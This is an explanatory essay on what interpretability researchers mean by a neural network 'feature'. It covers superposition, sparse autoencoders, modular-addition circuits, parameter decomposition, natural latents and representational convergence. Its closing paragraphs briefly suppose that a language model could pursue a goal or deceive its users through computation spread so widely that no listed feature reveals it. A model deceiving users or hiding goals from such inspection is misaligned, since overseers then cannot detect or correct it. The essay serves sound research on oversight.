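# What a neural network feature is: realist, real-pattern and deflationary accounts

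## What interpretability researchers mean by a feature

In research on neural networks, a feature is a unit that researchers use to explain what a trained network holds or computes. Examples include a curve detector in a network that classifies photographs, and whatever becomes active in a language model when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The term is used mainly in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain what a network does by working out the computations inside it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), which proposes a definition of that field, calls the feature the "fundamental unit" of a network's representations.

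Researchers agree much less on what sort of thing a feature is. Tools for finding features return different ones when an analyst changes the settings, and people disagree about whether any settings are the right ones. So a researcher who claims that "this model has the concept of consent" could be reporting a discovery about the network, describing a useful way of sorting its inner states, or stating little more than a fact about the tool. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of what the tools do.

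### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for the token, often several thousand of them, called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, the layers work on one running list called the residual stream. Each component reads the stream and adds its output to it (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

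Interpretability researchers usually picture a list of $n$ numbers as a point in $n$-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. The dot product, found by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, gives how far an activation extends along a direction. Some directions seem to carry meaning. In an early result on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for single words, taking the list for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gave roughly the list for "queen".

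Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generalise from cases like this to what the field calls the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols:

$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the input. The strengths may depend on the input in very complicated ways, as long as the activation is a sum of the directions weighted by those strengths. The hypothesis has known exceptions, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

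### Why single neurons failed as units

The neuron, a single number in the list, was the obvious candidate for a unit, but it only makes sense as one in some parts of a network. In a transformer's MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, which transform each token's list separately), a nonlinear function acts on each number individually, which gives a reason to treat each number as a unit. The residual stream has no such function. One could apply an invertible linear map to every list there and undo it in the weights that read the lists. The model's outputs would stay the same, though the numbers in each slot would be quite different.

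Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in the team's own small language model that is active on Korean text, English dialogue, HTTP requests and academic citations. A researcher who knows that such a neuron is active still knows little about what the network is processing.

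A neuron can become polysemantic in more than one way. If two features at right angles, each on its own neuron, are rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though the network has lost no information and has enough neurons for both. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to distinguish polysemantic neurons from crowding. Bricken and colleagues describe another way. A network might have one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the average loss (the penalty that training reduces) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to both inputs.

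So polysemantic neurons are a good reason to look for other units, but they do not establish superposition, the explanation most researchers have in mind when they look for those units.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, as directions that are not at right angles. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but Shi and colleagues show how it can hold three features, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

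$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). We read the features back by taking the activation's dot product with each feature's direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1. Features 2 and 3 are absent, but their readings are −1 because their directions are not perpendicular to feature 1's, an effect called interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, turns the readings into 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. This works whenever only one of the three features is present, at any strength.

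Errors arise when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readings after the ReLU are ½, ½ and 0, so both are too low. If all three features are present at equal strength, their arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0). An input with no features gives the same activation, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Superposition is useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, so they rarely occur together.

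Real layers have room for many more features because they have far more than two dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also found that networks learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

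In these toy networks, the experimenters supplied the features. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, though most tools for finding features are built on the assumption that it is true.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows the directions in a trained language model in advance, so analysts have to estimate them from activations. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on many activations from one place in the model. The SAE learns a dictionary, which is a list of directions whose weighted sums approximate the activations. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, a useful term because it doesn't imply that the entry corresponds to anything in the network.

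The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation into a strength for each latent:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The activation $h$ is a list of $n$ numbers. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, one row per latent, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $m$ learned offsets. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with $h$ and adds that row's offset, which acts as a threshold when it is negative. The ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, and $z$ is the resulting list of $m$ strengths. Analysts usually make $m$ much larger than $n$.

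The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is another learned offset. The equation has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with $z$ and $d$ in place of $f$ and $w$. Researchers who use the method hope that the latents' strengths and directions match features of the network, but the equation does not establish that they do.

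Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(|z_1| + |z_2| + \dots + |z_m|)$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, an SAE with enough latents could copy every activation perfectly using directions that an analyst couldn't interpret. The penalty sums the latents' strengths. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. An SAE could lower the sum without changing the copy by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. To prevent this, analysts fix the length of each direction at one or include the lengths in the penalty.

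The SAE's training loss doesn't measure how later layers use the activation. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because researchers can then use effects on the network's output as a separate check. It also means an SAE can reach a low loss with latents that play no part in the network's own computation.

Analysts choose an SAE's width, which is the number of latents, $m$, and its sparsity level, or L0, which is the average number of latents active on one input. They adjust L0 through $\lambda$, or fix it with a "top-k" SAE, which keeps the $k$ strongest latents and sets the others to zero. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as common values of $k$. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were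 active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The plane with three features shows why the settings matter. Suppose an SAE has three latents that match the three directions. When features 1 and 2 occur together at strength 1, simple dot-product readings rebuild the activation at half its proper length. A fourth latent that points along the combined activation can rebuild it exactly on its own. This fourth latent is an artefact because the example was built with three features, but an analyst who had only the activations could not use that fact to rule it out.

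Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe a cleaner case in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, where a network represents three colours and three shapes. A blue square activates two latents in a dictionary of six, with one for each colour and each shape, but only one in a dictionary of nine, with one for each combination. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each is present at strength 1, the penalty for the blue square is 2λ with six latents and √2 λ, about 1.41λ, with nine, because the combined vector has length √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the total loss is lower with the combinations once the dictionary is wide enough to hold them.

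### One word for several things

Researchers do not always use "feature" for the same kind of thing. In the strictest sense, a feature is a computational primitive, one of the variables with which the network's own algorithm works. Bricken and colleagues lean towards this sense when they suppose that there is a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which more complex ones arise, and call the members of that set "features". More often in practice, a feature is a salient property of the input that the network represents and that an experimenter can manipulate to change the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a feature in this second sense, as a geometric structure in activation space that is predictive of a concept and "causally relevant" to it. A direction can meet that definition without being a computational primitive. They point out that a direction which steers a model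 towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only structure behind refusal, or the whole of it.

Theoretical work often takes features as given. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) postulate that every activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, then derive and test the consequences. For the experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues generate random numbers to serve as the features because, they explain, "we don't have any ground truth for features".

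Researchers move between these uses, sometimes within a page. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. They find "any function of the input" too loose, since it would make a mixture of cat and car a feature, and properties that humans understand too narrow, since a network might find some chemical structure that no one yet grasps. They tentatively settle on properties for which a sufficiently large network would reliably set aside a neuron, and admit that this is "slightly circular". In their experiments, though, the features are the random numbers. Templeton and colleagues introduce features as "meaningful concepts" that networks represent as directions, and shortly afterwards apply the same word to "the units of this high-dimensional layer", which are the latents of their SAE. These cannot be the same thing, because roughly 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary never became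 active over a sample of ten million tokens, and nobody would count those as concepts that the model represents.

Some researchers have tried to make the term more precise. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" in what it calls the "technical meaning", a unit in an SAE, and treats the relation between such units and human concepts as a question to investigate. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, defines a feature as "simply a subspace" of the representation and requires further evidence before anyone calls it meaningful. It lists neurons, directions, dictionary entries and components of circuits as four kinds of object that are called features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different ambiguity, between the vehicle of a representation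 and its content. For a Golden Gate Bridge feature, the vehicle is the direction inside the network and the content is the bridge. "Feature" can mean either, so "the model has a consent feature" may be about a direction or about what that direction represents.

### How much a claim about a feature asserts

Even once "feature" is defined, claims about a feature can be stronger or weaker. Shi and colleagues sort these claims into six levels, which, applied to consent, are roughly as follows.

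| Level | What it asserts about consent |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder that sees the activation predicts whether the text concerns consent better than a stated predictor that does not see it. |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy. |
| Identification | A sample of activations is enough to recover the direction itself, up to order, sign and scale. |
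| Functional substitution | The network behaves as before when reconstructions replace its activations. |
| Causal deployment | Turning the feature up or down changes behaviour, and does so by the claimed route. |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes to which nobody fitted it. |

The levels need not be reached in order, since a feature's value can be accessible while the dictionary behind it remains unidentified. How much of that value can be recovered also depends on the kind of decoder. If two features point in opposite directions along a single line, and each is present on 5% of inputs independently of the other, a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 95% of the variance in each. The best linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe, the simplest and most common test for whether a network represents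 something, is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

Philosophically, identification matters most. Someone can accept that consent can be decoded from a model's activations, and that pushing those activations along a certain direction changes what the model writes about consent, but still doubt that there is one correct direction to recover.

### Canonical sets and the three views

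For Leask and colleagues, full success would mean finding a canonical set of units, one that is unique (no rival set does as well), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no member divides into smaller ones). In their example of colours and shapes, the nine-latent dictionary is not atomic, because "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square". A dictionary of the three colours alone would be incomplete. Uniqueness is harder to judge. The six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, so preferring the six-latent one requires a criterion other than reconstruction.

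Researchers disagree about whether real networks have a canonical set of features. Peng and colleagues prove that, if their postulate holds and the inputs are varied enough, only one efficient dictionary describes the activations exactly. Williams and colleagues reject the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition". Bricken and colleagues asked early on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", but declined to take a position.

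The concept of consent illustrates this choice. A narrow dictionary might contain one latent that is active on every sort of consent, including a patient's agreement to surgery, a partner's to sex and a website visitor's to tracking. A wider dictionary trained on the same activations might have a separate latent for each of these and none for consent in general. Researchers call this pattern feature splitting, and it is common enough to make the example realistic. There are three possible answers to whether the model has "the" concept of consent.

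- Realism about features: the network has one privileged set of variables, so either consent in general is among them or it is not, and a dictionary can get this right or wrong.
- The pattern view: features are real patterns, in a sense that comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and which of them to use depends on a purpose, so the general latent and the specific ones may all pick out something real.
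- Strong deflationism: talk of features summarises the network for us and names no parts of it, so neither dictionary has found consent inside the model, however useful its latents may be.

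## The realist view that a network has one correct set of variables

A realist about features thinks that something in the network determines which dictionary is right, whether or not anyone finds out. On this view, if a narrow dictionary has one latent for consent and a wide one has a latent for each kind of consent, at least one of them misdescribes the variables the network uses. The view resembles that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real states inside a person's head.

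A realist must explain what makes one set of variables the correct one. Realists have looked for the explanation in the network's weights, in the world the network learns about, and in the agreement between separately trained networks.

### The decompilation analogy

Programmers write source code with named variables, and a compiler turns it into processor instructions that keep the variables but not their names. A compiled banking program still stores the customer's balance in memory, subtracts withdrawals from it and compares it with zero. A reverse engineer who has only the instructions can work out which number is the balance by following what the program does with it.

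Realists see a trained network as much like a compiled program, and they see interpreting it as decompiling it. The weights correspond to the compiled instructions, the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs, and the features to the program's variables.

Nobody wrote source code for a language model, so there is no original to check a reverse engineer's result against. This weakens the realist's position less than it seems to. Programs written by hand in machine instructions have no separate source code either, yet a reverse engineer can still be right or wrong about where such a program stores an account balance. The claim is true or false because of how the instructions use the stored number, and a network's weights also use its activations in some definite way.

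A more serious difficulty is that different source programs can compile to identical instructions. If one programmer writes "twice x" and another writes "x plus x", the processor does the same thing for both. A decompiler therefore recovers a family of equivalent programs, and a realist has to hope that they differ only in trivial ways.

### A network that adds by rotating

The best-known success of this approach is the analysis of a small, one-layer transformer that learned to add whole numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Here the count returns to zero after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on under a third of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It learned to answer the remaining pairs correctly too, and the researchers set out to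 find how.

The network turns each number into an angle. For an input $a$ it holds $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number, the frequency. It does the same for the other input, $b$. Adding the numbers then amounts to adding the angles, and two school identities do that:

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

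$$\sin(\omega(a+b)) = \sin(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) + \cos(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

The last step gives every candidate answer $c$ a score, which is

$$\cos(\omega(a+b-c)) = \cos(\omega(a+b))\cos(\omega c) + \sin(\omega(a+b))\sin(\omega c)$$

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other candidate. With a single frequency, the margin can be small. At frequency 1, for example, an answer off by one scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

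They tested the account by ablation, which means deleting part of a network's computation to see how that affects the network. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the network's output worsened its performance, while deleting any other frequency did not.

This is strong evidence for realism about this network. Nobody supplied the sines and cosines, and we can use the account to predict which deletions will do damage. A realist can also explain why a table of all 12,769 answers is a worse account, even though it agrees with the network on every input. The table gives no reason to expect that the network depends on five particular waves.

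Even here, more than one pair of variables would work. The cosine and sine at one frequency are two waves a quarter-turn apart, and any other such pair at that frequency would carry the same information. The weights determine the frequency and the plane in which the angle turns, but we choose the axes in that plane. So a realist about this network should count the angle as one two-dimensional variable, and should not expect every variable to be a single direction.

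### The middle layer

The network's middle layer, an MLP block, was harder to understand. The identities need products such as $\cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b)$, and a layer of ReLUs has no multiplication in it. Nanda and colleagues ran every possible input and argued that multiplication described the layer's output well, but they did not explain how ReLUs could multiply. A later proposal relied on the identity

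$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

and supposed that the layer approximates each square with a chain of straight segments, which ReLUs can easily produce.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found a different mechanism in a close variant of the network. Each neuron there receives roughly the sum $\cos(\omega a + \varphi) + \cos(\omega b + \varphi)$, with its own phase $\varphi$. That sum equals

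$$2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)$$

The neuron applies a ReLU and adds the result to the score of each candidate $c$ with weight $\cos(\omega c + 2\varphi)$. The phases of the neurons spread around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral over all phases:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)\right]\cos(\omega c + 2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$$

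The right-hand side is the earlier score, up to a constant. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. The factor that depends on $a-b$ only scales the scores at one frequency, and having several frequencies compensates when that factor is small.

Someone who doubts realism could argue from this history that there may never have been a fact about what the layer was "really" doing. Researchers had every weight from the start, and only their description of the layer changed.

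That conclusion doesn't follow. Someone can have all the information that determines a fact and still not know it, as when they write down a very large number without knowing its factors. The descriptions also weren't equally good. The integral explains why the phases spread around the circle and why the output weights use twice the input phase, and it let Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error without running every input. The proposal about squares gives no reason to expect any of this. For this layer, then, the revision looks like the discovery of a previously unknown fact.

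It is less clear what the knowledge is about. No single neuron holds the integral, which describes what many neurons do together. A realist may have to say that the network's variables are the input angles and output scores, and that "numerical integration" describes how the network gets from one to the other. The most convincing examples of recovered variables also come from small networks with artificial tasks like this one, where researchers already knew the relevant mathematics.

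### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

Researchers have no trigonometric identity to guide them in a language model, and most use dictionaries of activations instead. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) makes the realist's complaint that such methods do not yet provide "a canonical way to factor the model itself". If training encodes mechanisms in the weights, it is natural to look for them there.

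In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) support the complaint with an experiment on transcoders. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that can replace an MLP block, using sparse latents to predict the block's output from its input. They replaced all four MLP blocks of a small language model with transcoders trained to work together, and the model's loss rose by as little as 0.32. When the same transcoders received the original model's activations, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2. A faithful copy of each block should do at least as well on the true inputs as on distorted ones. These transcoders had learned to correct for one another's errors, which the original blocks never had to do.

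Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025, but it took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more robust version that takes less compute and recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately. The 2026 version is the first of the three that its developers applied to a whole language model.

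It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + u_C v_C^\top$$

Piece $c$ takes the dot product of an activation $h$ with $v_c$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Almost any matrix can be split up like this in endless ways, so the method needs further requirements. The pieces, with a small remainder, must add up to the original weights. Only a few pieces should matter on any one input. Each should be as simple as possible, since otherwise the whole network would count as a single piece. Removing the pieces that don't matter on an input, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the model's output.

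The words "in any combination" matter most because they rule out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a fraudulent decomposition with a separate piece for every training example, each built to give the right output for that example alone. This reproduces the model perfectly if an analyst always switches off every other piece, but if a few of the others stay on, they add wrong answers to the right one. During training, the method therefore tries random partial removals and also searches for the removals that do the most damage.

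They applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The most important result for realism concerns splitting. When they varied the number of available pieces from half the usual allowance to four times it, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens in every case. With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. One would expect a method to stop at about the same number, despite having room for more, if it had run out of things to find.

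The pieces can also span several of the components that the architecture defines. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, consist of several "heads", and researchers often treat a head as a unit. In this model, several heads in one layer attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a single pair of pieces that spans those heads, and removing the pair's contribution destroyed that attention in all of them. A decompiler should be able to find mechanisms like this one, which the architecture doesn't mark out.

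Other results from the same work are much worse for realism. Bushnaq and colleagues reran the decomposition from a different random start and matched each piece with its closest counterpart in the other run. The average similarity was about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and untrained pieces score 0.13. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 or 0.81, depending on the type. So the method that resists splitting finds a stable number of pieces, but not the same pieces each time. The model's tolerance for removals was also limited. Damaging combinations of removals found by a short search changed its output moderately, but those found by a search sixteen times longer wrecked it, even though they involved only supposedly unimportant pieces.

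Bushnaq and colleagues themselves think it quite possible that there is no single set of true mechanisms but "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to the network. They add that calling these components the network's mechanisms requires accepting that networks outside the toy cases have mechanisms at all.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, also think that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition describes what the model actually does. They therefore tie each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations and learn the two together. To test this on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, they gave a judge four texts on which a piece was active and one on which it was inactive. The judge identified the text on which the piece was inactive 62% of the time for their pieces and 20% of the time,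 which is chance, for pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

This is a practical success that extends to a model with eight billion parameters, but it weakens the original argument for analysing the weights. If activations are needed to narrow down the choice, the result depends on the texts that produced them, and any ambiguity in dictionaries of activations may return. Cao and colleagues even show that a transcoder is a special case of their method. The weights constrain what the network's variables could be by ruling out lookup tables and other false candidates, but no method has yet shown that they leave only one.

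### Concepts that the world makes convenient

A realist could instead say that the world privileges some variables. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, whose main proponent is the alignment researcher John Wentworth, the structure of the world makes certain concepts so useful that a wide range of minds will arrive at them. A network trained on enough of the world would then learn those concepts from it, and a good dictionary would be one that finds them.

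In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem that makes part of this idea exact. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model contains a hidden variable that explains how the two parts are related. Statisticians call this variable a latent, which here does not mean a dictionary entry. The theorem uses three conditions to specify when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable, $\Lambda$, is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's variable is.

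- Agreement: both models assign the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Mediation: once the hidden variable is known, the two parts carry no further information about each other. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out the hidden variable, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

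A variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. If the agents agree and both of their hidden variables mediate, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her variable is also redundant.

Bob's variable mediates, so everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common must pass through it. Alice's variable can be determined from either part alone, so it belongs to what they have in common, and Bob's variable must therefore determine it. The converse also holds. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable, because once $X_1$ is known, it gives no further information about $X_2$. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her variable must be a function of $X_1$. By the same argument, it must be a function of $X_2$, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

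Temperature is the standard example. Any moderately large chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are nearly independent. The theorem still applies when such conditions hold only approximately, as they do in practice. In one worked case, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first result is only 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that, given the coin's bias, the uncertainty about that result is at most about 0.12 bits.

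The guarantee appeals to realists because it doesn't depend on what Alice and Bob are made of. Any two natural latents over the same parts of the world determine each other, so in a sense the world determines a single variable. Wentworth and Lorell also give an informal reason to expect minds to use it. A natural latent contains the least information that accounts for the relation between the parts, so a system with limited capacity would tend to keep that information and discard the rest.

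However, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's state contains enough information to work out Alice's variable, not that Bob has a separate component for it. The proof depends on a Bob who stores $X_1$, a whole chunk of gas, without storing its temperature separately. The theorem therefore supports realism less than it may seem to, because it concerns representation and not the identification, in the previous section's terms, that realism needs.

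Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one must be a quantity that can be worked out from either part alone, and the two parts must be independent once it is known. Temperature comes close, but consent probably doesn't. Suppose the two parts are what a patient said before an operation and what the surgeon did afterwards. Surgeons sometimes operate without consent, so their conduct doesn't settle whether the patient agreed. Other things, such as the urgency of the operation, also affect both parts, so the two are still related once we know whether the patient agreed. Other choices of $X_1$ and $X_2$ might work better, but then the concept is natural relative to a way of dividing up the world, which the theorem takes as given.

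### Whether separately trained networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell cite experiments as evidence that concepts converge in practice. If networks with different designs and training data learn the same features, it would be odd to regard those features as artefacts of a tool or a matter of taste.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known statement of the idea, proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and the other from text. Activations of two networks can't be compared number by number, so the paper compares relations between inputs. For each image in a captioned set, one of the paper's measures finds the ten other images nearest to it in the vision model's space and the ten other captions nearest to the image's caption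 in the language model's space. It then counts how many of the ten images have their captions among the ten captions. This overlap was larger for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this trend came from how similarity was measured. Some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions even when two sets of activations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep models because they have more layers to compare. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recorded the scores of the mismatched pairs, and counted only the amount by which the original score exceeded a threshold set by those scores.

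Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well two models agree on the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks come to agree on which inputs are close to one another, but not on how far apart they are.

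Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute both halves of that conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the correction can hide convergence when it is applied to the best match over all layers. For one family of language models, it turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA in language models kept the sign of its trend, so in their view global convergence "remains open". They also point out that overlap between neighbours is a weak form of agreement, because stretching the distances in a space unevenly leaves every input with the same neighbours as long as the order of the distances stays the same.

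A high score need not come from anything the networks learned, either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models. The average was 0.864 between untrained models with random weights, so the shared architecture and inputs must account for much of the similarity. Among the trained models, the agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model computes its answer.

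Researchers still disagree widely about how to interpret this evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no agreement on what the representations converge to. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that the hypothesis can't be assessed until its supporters specify which differences between two representations to ignore. If they ignore too many, almost any two representations count as the same on a small enough sample. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosopher's objection that, without an account of what determines a representation's content, an alignment score could reflect a chance correlation rather than a shared subject matter. The safest conclusion is that capable networks capture many of the same local similarities between inputs, and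 that stronger claims depend on the measure used.

Suppose, though, that the strongest claim were true, and two networks agreed exactly on the distance between every pair of inputs. Their activations would then be the same up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift. If $R$ is the rotation and the first network's activation is a weighted sum of directions, then

$$h = f_1 w_1 + \dots + f_d w_d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Rh = f_1 (R w_1) + \dots + f_d (R w_d)$$

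Every dictionary for the first network would carry over to the second, with the same strengths but rotated directions. This helps the realist in one way, because any features the first network has would also be in the second.

The word "every" causes the trouble. For the network that represents three colours and three shapes, both the dictionary of six latents and the dictionary of nine would carry over to its twin. The nine coloured shapes sit at the same nine points whichever dictionary an analyst uses, so agreement about where the points are can't decide between the dictionaries. Such agreement also wouldn't show that later layers in the two networks do the same thing with those points. Shared similarity structure therefore does not imply shared features in the realist's sense, and the agreement that researchers have measured is much weaker than the perfect case.

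Convergence counts against the strongest deflationary views. If dictionaries only reflected an analyst's habits, we would have no reason to expect a vision model and a language model to represent the same scenes as similar. They do so because both respond to regularities in the data. But someone can accept that these regularities exist without accepting that there is a single correct way to divide them into variables.

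### The strong feature hypothesis and what a realist can give up

Critics of realism within interpretability research call its boldest version the strong feature hypothesis. It combines two claims. The first is that a network computes entirely with directions in activation space, each of which has a specific function. The critics accept a weaker version of this claim, that many things are represented as directions. The second is that each direction has one meaning that a person could understand by looking at that direction in isolation. If both claims were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network.

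Few researchers explicitly defend the hypothesis, but the critics argue that some plans make sense only if it is true, such as the proposal to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous.

Their objection to the second claim is that programs contain variables with no meaning outside the program. A loop counter, which records how many times a step has run, is real, but one can't understand it by asking which inputs make it large, because it makes sense only to someone who knows what the loop is for. A network might have many such variables, and a method that ranks latents by how well they match human concepts would discard them.

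The critics dispute the first claim by arguing that a system can know something without having any component that represents it. Suppose that a chess program prefers one move to another because it searched two hundred moves ahead and the first move led to better positions. At some point the program must store its choice as a number, but no component need represent why the move is better, because the reason is spread over the whole search. If a language model pursued a goal or deceived its users this way, a complete list of its features could omit the goal or the deception.

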